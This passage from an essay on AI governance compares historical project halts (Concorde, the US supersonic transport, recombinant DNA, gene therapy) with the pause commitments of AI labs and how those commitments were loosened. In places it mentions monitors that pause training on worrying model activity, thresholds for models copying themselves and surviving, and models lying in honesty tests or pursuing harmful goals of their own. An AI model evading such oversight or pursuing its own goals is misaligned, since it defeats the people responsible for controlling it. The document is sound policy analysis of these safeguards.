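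Boeing promised customers that they wouldn't need a particular safety measure, so using that measure would break the promise. A delivery date is less restrictive, because engineers can still add a precaution that takes no extra time. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent would be to guarantee a large customer that new models will never have tighter restrictions than old ones. If tests then showed that the next model needed tighter restrictions, the lab would owe compensation for imposing them. A prediction that AI will cure most diseases by 2036 doesn't commit a lab to avoiding any particular precaution.

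The general vision still mattered in the Shuttle's case. Without the prospect of cheap and frequent flights, NASA probably wouldn't have attracted so many customers, and the president probably wouldn't have decided to rely on the Shuttle. These users then needed launches on set dates, which constrained the programme. The constraint wasn't mainly legal. NASA could have charged customers a penalty for changing their launch dates but never did, and it rearranged other flights to suit them. Moving one satellite changed the cargo on four missions.

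Boeing's case fits poorly with the idea that talk of abundance is the source of the problem. The constraint came from an ordinary sales term that would have saved airlines some money on training, and nobody at Boeing had promised to transform the economy. A lab could agree to a similar term, or refuse one, whether or not its leaders talk about abundance.

Some of the contrast may reflect where investigators looked. The House committee received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and set out to examine commercial pressure. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents from Cruise but searched them for what employees knew about one crash and whom they told. An equally broad investigation of Cruise might have found emails in which someone rejected a precaution because of the revenue forecast.

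### Three cases chosen because they went wrong

These programmes are well known because people died or suffered serious injuries, so they can't show how often promises lead to such results. Suppose that 90% of large engineering programmes are under pressure to meet a promise. If the pressure has no effect on safety, an investigator who picks three disasters at random will find pressure in all three about 73% of the time. If the pressure doubles the risk of disaster, the figure rises only to 85%. Finding pressure in all three is therefore only weak evidence that it makes disasters more likely.

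Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer too. Engineers on successful programmes also raise alarms, and some of those are mistaken. Forkner wrote that failing to avoid simulator training for a MAX warning system would be a "planet-killer" for the aircraft. People probably write similar things about deadlines at companies whose products work well, but his remark sounds damning after two crashes.

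This problem affects the Boeing emails less than it affects the crashes. The emails record employees avoiding features because of a promise, and they would do so even if no MAX had crashed. They show that a promise can influence engineers in this way, but not how often it does. A fairer sample would also include programmes that governments or companies halted despite large promises, such as several supersonic airliners, and programmes that paused briefly and then continued. Such pauses attract little attention. In 1985, for example, NASA cancelled a mission while it had the same flight target as when it launched Challenger, but hardly anyone studies that decision because nothing went wrong afterwards.

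## Halts despite large promises: supersonic airliners, recombinant DNA and gene therapy

In the 1960s Britain and France began building a supersonic airliner together, and the United States began a larger, faster one. Both projects hoped to sell to the same airlines, and both aircraft would produce sonic booms that people might mistake for explosions. Britain tried to leave the joint project in 1964, but it and France finished their aircraft, Concorde. Congress ended the American project in 1971, before its aircraft had flown. This is about the closest historical match to the missing comparison between AI labs, but the decisions were largely about money. Biologists halted some recombinant DNA work in 1974, and the US drug regulator halted some gene therapy trials in 2003, because the work might be dangerous. Both let most of it resume within months. These halts are closer to what a lab would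 do.

### Concorde and the missing exit

Concorde never had a good commercial case. In November 1962 a committee of British ministers told the Cabinet that the proposal could not be justified on normal economic grounds (Owen 2002, *Concorde*). Officials then expected development to cost £150–170 million. Nick Gardner prepared the government's cost estimates from 1964. At a 1998 seminar of people who had worked on Concorde, transcribed in the same book, he said that no appraisal had ever shown any chance of recovering the development costs.

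The two governments signed anyway. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has only seven short articles. Britain and France agreed to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, and the agreement has no article on how either could leave. The July draft had covered only further feasibility studies, which the Treasury had capped at £50,000.

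Britain deliberately left an exit clause out of the agreement. When Christopher Benjamin, a ministry official, asked about this, Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, replied that with a project this big "you cannot start out on the assumption that you are going to stop". Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard another reason from her colleagues, that the French usually backed out of such projects. So Britain seems to have wanted to hold France to the agreement, but within two years Britain wanted to leave.

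A new Labour government took office in October 1964, found a large trade deficit and decided to cancel Concorde. Its law officers advised that France would win a case at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, and that damages might be about £200 million. They had to estimate the sum because the agreement set no payment for termination, as the aviation minister Roy Jenkins told Parliament that November (Hansard, 1964). Denza, who did the research, said that Britain would have had to cover France's losses. France would then have had all the credit for the aircraft while Britain paid half the bill. Her estimate kept rising with the cost of the aircraft, so Britain would owe more the longer it waited to leave.

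The £200 million in damages would have been more than twice Britain's half of the 1962 cost estimate, though the estimate had risen by 1964. Britain eventually spent about £880 million, so paying the damages would probably have been cheaper, even allowing for inflation. Ministers couldn't know that at the time, and because they underestimated the cost of staying, the damages looked worse by comparison than they were.

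Jenkins also expected critics to bring up the wasted £200 million whenever the government refused to pay for something else, and he thought the damages would seem more real to voters than the savings. In January 1965 the government gave in.

France may have been bluffing. Jenkins later heard from senior people that the French had been about to accept cancellation, though he could never confirm it. He thought Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching France confidentially, and that its sudden public announcement had saved the project. Handel Davies, an official at the Paris talks, was sure his French counterparts were ready to go to court, though he couldn't speak for their ministers. These recollections come from a seminar held 34 years later and can't settle the question. If Jenkins was right, a lab that wants to pause a joint project should talk to its partner before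 telling the public.

Every few months, British ministers looked again for a way to leave the Concorde project. In March 1969 the attorney general put the risk of unacceptable costs at fifty-fifty, according to History of Government's *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). Tony Benn, the technology minister, reminded the Cabinet that 16,000 people were building the aircraft. Half of them worked in Bristol, where Benn was an MP. By early 1974 British and French officials had concluded that Concorde was not viable. Sakade writes that the prime minister, Harold Wilson, would have preferred to pay for cancellation, while France wanted to build 19 aircraft instead of 16. That July Wilson and the French president settled on 16, in a meeting that one official remembered as taking 15 minutes.

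Airlines had reserved 74 Concordes by 1967, but the head of the British manufacturer called the reservations "phoney orders" because they didn't commit the airlines to buy. Almost all the airlines withdrew in 1973. The British and French governments in effect gave 14 aircraft to their national airlines.

### The American supersonic transport

President Kennedy announced the American project in June 1963, the day after Pan Am said it was reserving Concordes. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) reports that he limited the government's contribution to $750 million and expected manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development cost. Boeing won the contract. The company and the FAA, which ran the programme, thought they could sell 500 aircraft even if governments banned supersonic flight over land. Without a ban, Boeing's managers hoped to sell as many as 1,200. At $40 million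 each, sales would total $20 billion to $48 billion.

Kennedy also wrote down in advance what might justify stopping or redirecting the project: technical problems that engineers couldn't solve, poor economics, or sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. This was close to a pause commitment. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history of the programme, argues that all three had happened by 1969. Kennedy's proposal had likened a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to a nearby explosion, and Boeing's redesigned aircraft would have produced 3.5 while accelerating. In 1964 the government had tested much weaker booms over Oklahoma City, eight times a day for months. By the end, only 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with them.

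President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. A panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts, and most of the panels of a government committee were also highly critical. Nixon continued anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

Kennedy's conditions failed because the people who had to apply them were promoting the aircraft. Garwin told Congress that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one. The weight limit began at 350,000 pounds, and the design reached 750,000. Some advisers also stopped objecting. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, opposed the project in March 1969 but backed the president's decision a year later, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier". A lab's pause commitment could fail in the same way if the managers responsible for a model can also relax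 the tests it has to pass.

Congress had funded the project by large majorities until then, but opponents had begun to organise. William Shurcliff, a physicist, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in his spare time. The league had about 4,000 members and provided most of the money for the American campaign. When the government sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts each state could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the aircraft than they would get back.

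In 1970 the House of Representatives approved funding for the American supersonic airliner by only 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41 (Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act*, 2023). A compromise kept the project going until March 1971, when the House voted 218 to 204 against further funding (Papers Past's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*) and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46 (Time's *How the SST Died*). Nixon's administration tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37. It then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested (The Press' *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

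Congress gave up a lot when it cancelled the supersonic airliner. A New Zealand editorial from March 1971 (Papers Past) put spending so far at $860 million and the final bill at about $1.1 billion, which implies that stopping would cost about $240 million more. Supporters argued that it was foolish to cancel after spending so much, and pointed out that 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft (HistoryNet). The cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink, when a slump at Boeing had already pushed unemployment in the Seattle area toward 14%.

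### Why one project stopped and the other didn't

The treaty best explains why Britain failed to leave, because ministers who wanted to cancel received the same legal warning year after year. It doesn't explain why France wanted to continue. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* suggests that Britain and France needed the prestige, whereas the United States already had the Apollo programme and could decide on cost alone. That probably fits France better than Britain, whose ministers kept trying to leave.

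Control of funding also mattered. The American project needed new money from Congress, so a narrow majority could end it by voting no. In Britain, Concorde continued unless ministers acted to stop it, and they might have been taken to court if they did. Parliamentary committees examined it repeatedly, with little apparent effect.

Organised opposition probably mattered mainly because Congress held those votes. Britain also had campaigners, and Shurcliff's league provided about a third of their support, but they had no comparable vote to win. Concorde was also harder to cancel because it had been flying since 1969 and people had seen it take off.

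Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case alone could have stopped the aircraft. The members were explaining their votes three years later, when doubts about the economics looked wise, so they may have overstated those doubts. But if Bell is right, the environmental objections succeeded only because the aircraft also looked like a waste of money. People who want a lab to withhold a dangerous model may not have an economic argument to add to their warnings, since the model may be very valuable.

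As an alternative to cancellation, Nixon promised in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* that production would not begin until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". Boeing would have built two prototypes in the meantime. William Proxmire, the senator who led the opposition, didn't believe restrictions would last. He predicted that airlines would begin with ocean routes, find them too limited for such expensive aircraft, and press for a few routes over land and eventually for all of them. Like Kydland and Prescott in their flood plain example, he thought the government should refuse before anyone had built.

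Concorde's later history is weak evidence against Proxmire's argument. The FAA banned commercial sonic booms over land in 1972, and Concorde did not fly supersonically over land. But only 14 Concordes were in service, so airlines had little reason to fight the rule. They would have had much more reason if they had been flying several hundred American supersonic aircraft.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

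In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. It promised to help them find out how genes work and what causes inherited disease. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the magazine *Medical World News* announced "Brand New Medical Potentials" in May 1973. But nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could make people ill.

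The scientists themselves called the halt. Paul Berg of Stanford University organised a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and on 26 July 1974 its members published a letter in *Science*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes what they asked their colleagues to put off:

- giving bacteria resistance to a drug when their species did not already have it;
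- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

They also advised colleagues to think hard before adding other animal DNA to bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. Most molecular biology could carry on as before.

The letter provided a way to end the moratorium by calling for an international meeting to assess the risks. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, about seven months later. *Trust in Science* notes that they refined the ban and lifted part of it. Most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched their estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

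Many of those who supported the pause wanted to do the experiments. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, signed the letter. In Europe, Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, who both hoped to use the technique, joined ten colleagues in asking the European Molecular Biology Organization to work out safety recommendations and provide special laboratories (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). A seven-month wait for better rules and equipment suited these scientists fairly well.

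Under the earlier decision rule, the researchers gave up little by pausing. D was close to zero because there were no sales to postpone, and K was small because they could work on something else in the same laboratories. A scientist might still have feared losing a discovery to a rival, but the letter applied to rivals too. The promise of medical benefits had no dates attached and had not yet drawn in investors who expected a product. That changed quickly. In 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech, which became one of the first companies to sell drugs made with the technique.

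If the same scientists had discovered the same risks in 1978, some would have had to answer to shareholders. They might have stopped anyway, but the 1974 moratorium doesn't show that they would have, or how scientists behave during a long pause.

### The gene therapy halts

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus. When the first trials began around 1990, researchers expected that in less than a decade they would be able to treat diseases caused by a single faulty gene, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

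In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disease and controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial was meant mainly to find a safe dose, so he had little to gain and volunteered to help others. He died four days after treatment from a severe immune reaction to the virus used to deliver the gene. Two monkeys given the therapy in earlier tests had already developed similar fatal liver damage (*CRISPR Gene Therapy*). In January 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the university's gene therapy trials.

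The 2003 halt is a closer parallel to withholding a powerful AI model, because the treatment worked. Doctors in France had used gene therapy on children born with almost no immune system, a condition that usually kills in infancy. In August 2002 one of the successfully treated children developed an illness like leukaemia. After learning of a second case, the FDA halted every US trial that used the same broad type of virus in blood stem cells in January 2003. Its advisers met at the end of February to discuss how trials for life-threatening diseases could resume safely, and the FDA eased the ban in April. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* gives these dates.

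Those two cases were a good warning, since the number of children in such trials who developed leukaemia later rose to five, one of whom died. But a three-month halt could also have harmed patients, because a child without an immune system can't safely wait long for treatment. The FDA reduced that risk by not halting other kinds of gene therapy and by considering the most seriously ill patients first.

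The trials restarted long before the field recovered. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* says development basically halted until a recent renaissance, while *Gene therapy* says only that the setbacks slowed it. The milder description seems more accurate, since researchers were running enough trials in 2003 for the FDA to need a ban. Funding became harder to find after Gelsinger's death, but it isn't clear how much the death, the regulator or disappointing results each contributed. Most of the treatments tried since 1990 had not worked well, and investors might have lost patience even if nobody had died.

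European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, more than 20 years after the promise of treatments within a decade. Several others have followed. The accidents did more lasting damage to gene therapy than the three-month ban did, which could give some comfort to a lab worried about a short pause.

### Conditions for a halt

These cases suggest that a halt is easier when few companies depend on the technology, an outside body can order the halt, only part of the work has to stop, and people know how that work could resume.

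| | Concorde, 1964 | US supersonic transport, 1971 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gene therapy, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Continued | Cancelled | Partly lifted after seven months | Eased after three months |
| Few companies depended on it | No | No | Yes | Yes, with no approved product in the US or Europe |
| An outside body could order a stop | Not without risking damages | Yes, Congress | No | Yes, the FDA |
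| Limited scope | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A route back | No | No | Yes, the Asilomar meeting | Yes, review by advisers |

The American airliner is the clearest exception to the condition about companies. Boeing, its engine maker and their suppliers stood to lose work during a slump. But the government was paying most of the cost, and HistoryNet notes that even Boeing and most of the airlines had doubts about the aircraft. The 92 to 3 vote for compensation suggests that another way to deal with dependence is to buy out the dependent companies, though this would cost far more for a leading AI lab.

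The biologists of 1974 paused recombinant DNA research without an outside body forcing them to. They were a small community, agreed about the danger, and gave up little. Where a lot of money was at stake, an outsider had to force the decision, as regulators also did with the 737 MAX and Cruise. That outsider must have no stake in the project's success. The FAA had the expertise to stop the supersonic transport but was also responsible for getting it built.

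The two biological halts were easier to accept because they were limited in scope and included a way to resume. Congress, however, cancelled an entire supersonic airliner with no plan to restart it. A cancellation can succeed without either condition because the people voting for it don't want the project back. A lab that pauses for safety usually wants to resume, and it could meet both conditions without anyone's permission by stating in advance which uses of a model it would stop and which test results would let it start again.

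Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, particularly since the biological halts met nearly all of them. The list of conditions also leaves out competition. The 1974 letter applied to every biologist who might do the experiments, and the FDA's order covered all the American trials of that type. Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner while Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on with theirs, which shows that a country can drop out of a race. But Nixon's reviewers had already told him that Concorde might never be viable, so the United States didn't expect to lose much by letting its rivals win. Few people at a leading AI lab would say they had so little to lose by letting other labs win.

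## What AI labs have written about when they would pause

The biologists who halted some recombinant DNA work in 1974 published a list of what they would stop and a plan for deciding when to restart. Several AI labs have also written pause commitments, beginning with OpenAI in 2018. Such a commitment is easy to publish while its conditions are far from being met. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed theirs as their models came closer to meeting the conditions, and the reasons they gave are some evidence of why pausing is hard.

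### OpenAI's offer to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

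OpenAI's 2018 commitment would have been triggered by a rival's success rather than a danger in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI would have had to stop competing altogether, which is a far bigger sacrifice than pausing for six weeks. But it could judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. It was also a nonprofit with no product to sell at the time, so it had few people to disappoint.

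In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI wrote that without the cap, it might be tempted to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". This is an unusually direct admission that a lab's obligations to investors could make it less cautious. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

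OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the offer to step aside, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn it. Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but gave no reason for leaving the offer out. He did expect "periods" in which OpenAI would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other labs before going further. He was predicting a joint pause, but did not say what would trigger it or who would call it.

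heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noticed how strongly the new principles emphasise economic benefits compared with the Charter. Altman used those benefits to explain why OpenAI was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which he attributed to a belief in universal prosperity. In the decision rule, those purchases increase K, the bills that continue during a pause. It is the clearest link any lab leader has drawn in these documents between abundance and the costs of stopping. Altman was defending purchases that he admitted "look weird", though, so he had a reason to emphasise the noblest motive. OpenAI also needs the computers to keep up with its rivals.

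### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It set if-then rules. If a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to delay training or release until it had stricter safeguards ready.

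In the first version, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, and to keep supplying customers with its existing models during the pause. The version in force since July 2026 has no such promise. The idea is still a good one, and Sharma (2026), who advises standards bodies on AI, recommends something similar in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Before approving a launch, Sharma says, boards should have the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue.

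Anthropic loosened several rules over the next two years, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The original policy would also have automatically required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. The same revision replaced that requirement with more tests and faster preparation.

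In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next level of security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model, and it began applying that level the same month. It argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from outsiders misusing the model. The change has a plausible technical justification, but an outsider can't tell whether convenience also played a part.

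The policy led Anthropic to build better filters to block requests for help with weapons, and to apply stricter safeguards in 2025 even though it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold. So a written commitment can change a lab's behaviour, at least when the cost is moderate. Anthropic (2026) called the costs of those safeguards reasonable and warned that the costs of later ones might not be.

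### The third version

That warning comes from the post announcing version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier promise to halt training or release whenever safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

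It still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

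Neither promise applies if several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. In April 2026 it also stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. But any company is free to pause, and a lab that commits to pausing gives up some of its freedom to continue.

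"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress in AI. If labs normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

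In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the second test would not be met if AI research sped up progress a great deal but other factors slowed it down by as much. The evaluation nonprofit METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, so METR's figure alone doesn't show that the threshold is close.

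Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth first. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

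Uncertain tests are a fairly weak reason to drop the promise, since Anthropic had already handled them by applying the safeguards anyway. A better reason is that the strictest safeguards were impossible, so a lab that kept the old rule might have had to stop without knowing when it could restart, while its rivals carried on. Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than redefining the safeguards would have been.

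In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic had clearly presented the earlier text as unconditional, and that making it conditional on other companies was a "massive" change. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant the promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so.

From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore less absolute than the commenter thought, and than Anthropic now describes it. The commenter is still right about the size of the change. Before 2026, Anthropic had to stop unless it invoked an exception, and now it has to stop only if one of two unusual situations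 arises.

### Benefits and the risk that others pose

The third version introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The earlier versions required it to keep risk below an acceptable level, in principle regardless of how useful the model was. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the acceptable level was 0.5%, Anthropic would have had to stop under the earlier versions, but under the third it could argue that the benefits justified the risk.

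A leader who expects AI to cure most diseases will see larger benefits from it than one who expects useful office software. This belief could affect a decision to pause even without pressure from investors, though that would not be an effect of public promises. Anthropic's wording about the benefits has become more confident. In October 2024, the company wrote in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that AI models had "the potential to bring about" transformative benefits. By May 2026, it believed they "will bring about" those benefits.

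The Risk Reports may also use what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models pose the danger anyway. Suppose a rival has already released a model that creates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic attack. If Anthropic releases an equally dangerous model, the chance might rise only to 1.1%, because most people who would misuse it could already use the rival's. Anthropic could then argue that it was responsible for only the added 0.1 percentage points.

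The argument can be sound for each lab and still lead to a bad result. If two labs have equally dangerous models, each can point to the other's as a reason to keep its own available, and neither takes responsibility for the 1%. The argument also depends on the lab's estimate of what its rivals' models can do.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve each Risk Report and make the final decision about development and release. If marginal risk analysis is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors, must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must then explain how it compared itself with competitors, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

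The rule makes the argument harder to use casually. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk analysis played a "major" role. If the chief executive and the officer judge this, the people who want to go ahead could avoid the extra approval by describing their argument differently. Sharma similarly asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals, and how the company would settle a disagreement between its managers, its board and the Trust.

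Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. On this danger, it relies on claims about the models themselves, for example that the expected harm from their known faults is low. This kind of argument doesn't need the board's approval. It also sets a harder test than a comparison with rivals, because it fails if the model is dangerous, whatever other companies are doing.

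### OpenAI's thresholds and the other labs' frameworks

OpenAI has had if-then rules since December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. A group of safety staff advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. A board committee can overrule those leaders.

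According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk doesn't rise.

In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it slowed its training work (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its thresholds, which mostly dated from 2023. The timing recalls the American supersonic airliner program, in which the FAA eased a specification each time Boeing missed it. But OpenAI also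 announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, so the new rules could be stricter.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Under it, Google would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if a model came close to a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025, Google added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google's internal governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

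In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing any model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack if the company couldn't reduce the danger. Meta could keep developing, but would not release, a model that gave attackers significant help without uniquely enabling an attack. The word "uniquely" means the commitment to stop no longer applies once a competitor's model can enable the same attack.

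The framework that Musk's company xAI adopted in August 2025 has the most precise limits. Under it, xAI would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for dangerous information in one test and lied less than half the time in a test of honesty. The honesty limit is very lenient.

All five labs signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise makes no exception for what rivals do, and the third version of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with it. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by choosing ones it expects to meet.

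| | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Competition with that rival | OpenAI, case by case | This is the trigger |
| Anthropic, 2023–25 | Safeguards aren't ready for a model's abilities | Training or release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | From 2024, it may lower its safeguards |
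| Anthropic, 2026 | A highly capable model, with either a clear lead or careful rivals | Development and release | The same two, plus the board and Trust for marginal risk arguments | No promise to delay if any close rival is careless |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | A High or Critical model without adequate safeguards | Release if High, development if Critical | Company leaders, under a board committee | It may adjust its requirements |
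| Google DeepMind, 2024–25 | A model nears a dangerous level before safeguards are ready | Development or release | Internal governance bodies | It may not adopt the framework |
| Meta, 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Development | Senior managers | The model is no longer unique |
| Seoul, 2024 | Risk exceeds the company's own threshold | Development and release | Each company | No exception |

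### Short waits with firmer rules

While the large commitments were becoming more conditional, labs adopted some small ones that leave less room for judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced automated monitors that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must immediately pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This rule requires a pause even when staff are unsure, whereas under the 2025 framework someone first has to conclude that the model has reached a threshold.

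On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, so that the model would not immediately speed up that work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the wait as an experiment. The wait doesn't depend on deciding how dangerous a model is, and the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could easily check whether the company had kept to it.

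Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. If a lab produced a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presented the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models. But it doesn't quote Amodei or an investor saying this, and competition explains the choice at least as well. Customers can use a new model during the wait, so it mainly slows the lab's research while rivals continue at full speed. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

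The wait seems to depend on Amodei's announcement alone, because two days later Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. If so, he could shorten or abandon the wait without asking the board. Anthropic hopes to formalise its recent measures, and in October it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

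### Who could hold a lab to its word

Each lab can rewrite its own policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This lets the public see when the company weakens a commitment, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

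Outsiders have few ways to enforce the policies. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. It lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Shareholders can't easily enforce the agreement behind the Trust either. Sharma points out that they must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case.

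California law is the main exception. Since January 2026, large AI developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore fine a lab for breaking its framework, but not for weakening it first. The fine is also tiny compared with the cost of a pause, which was $18 billion for the hypothetical lab in the earlier example.

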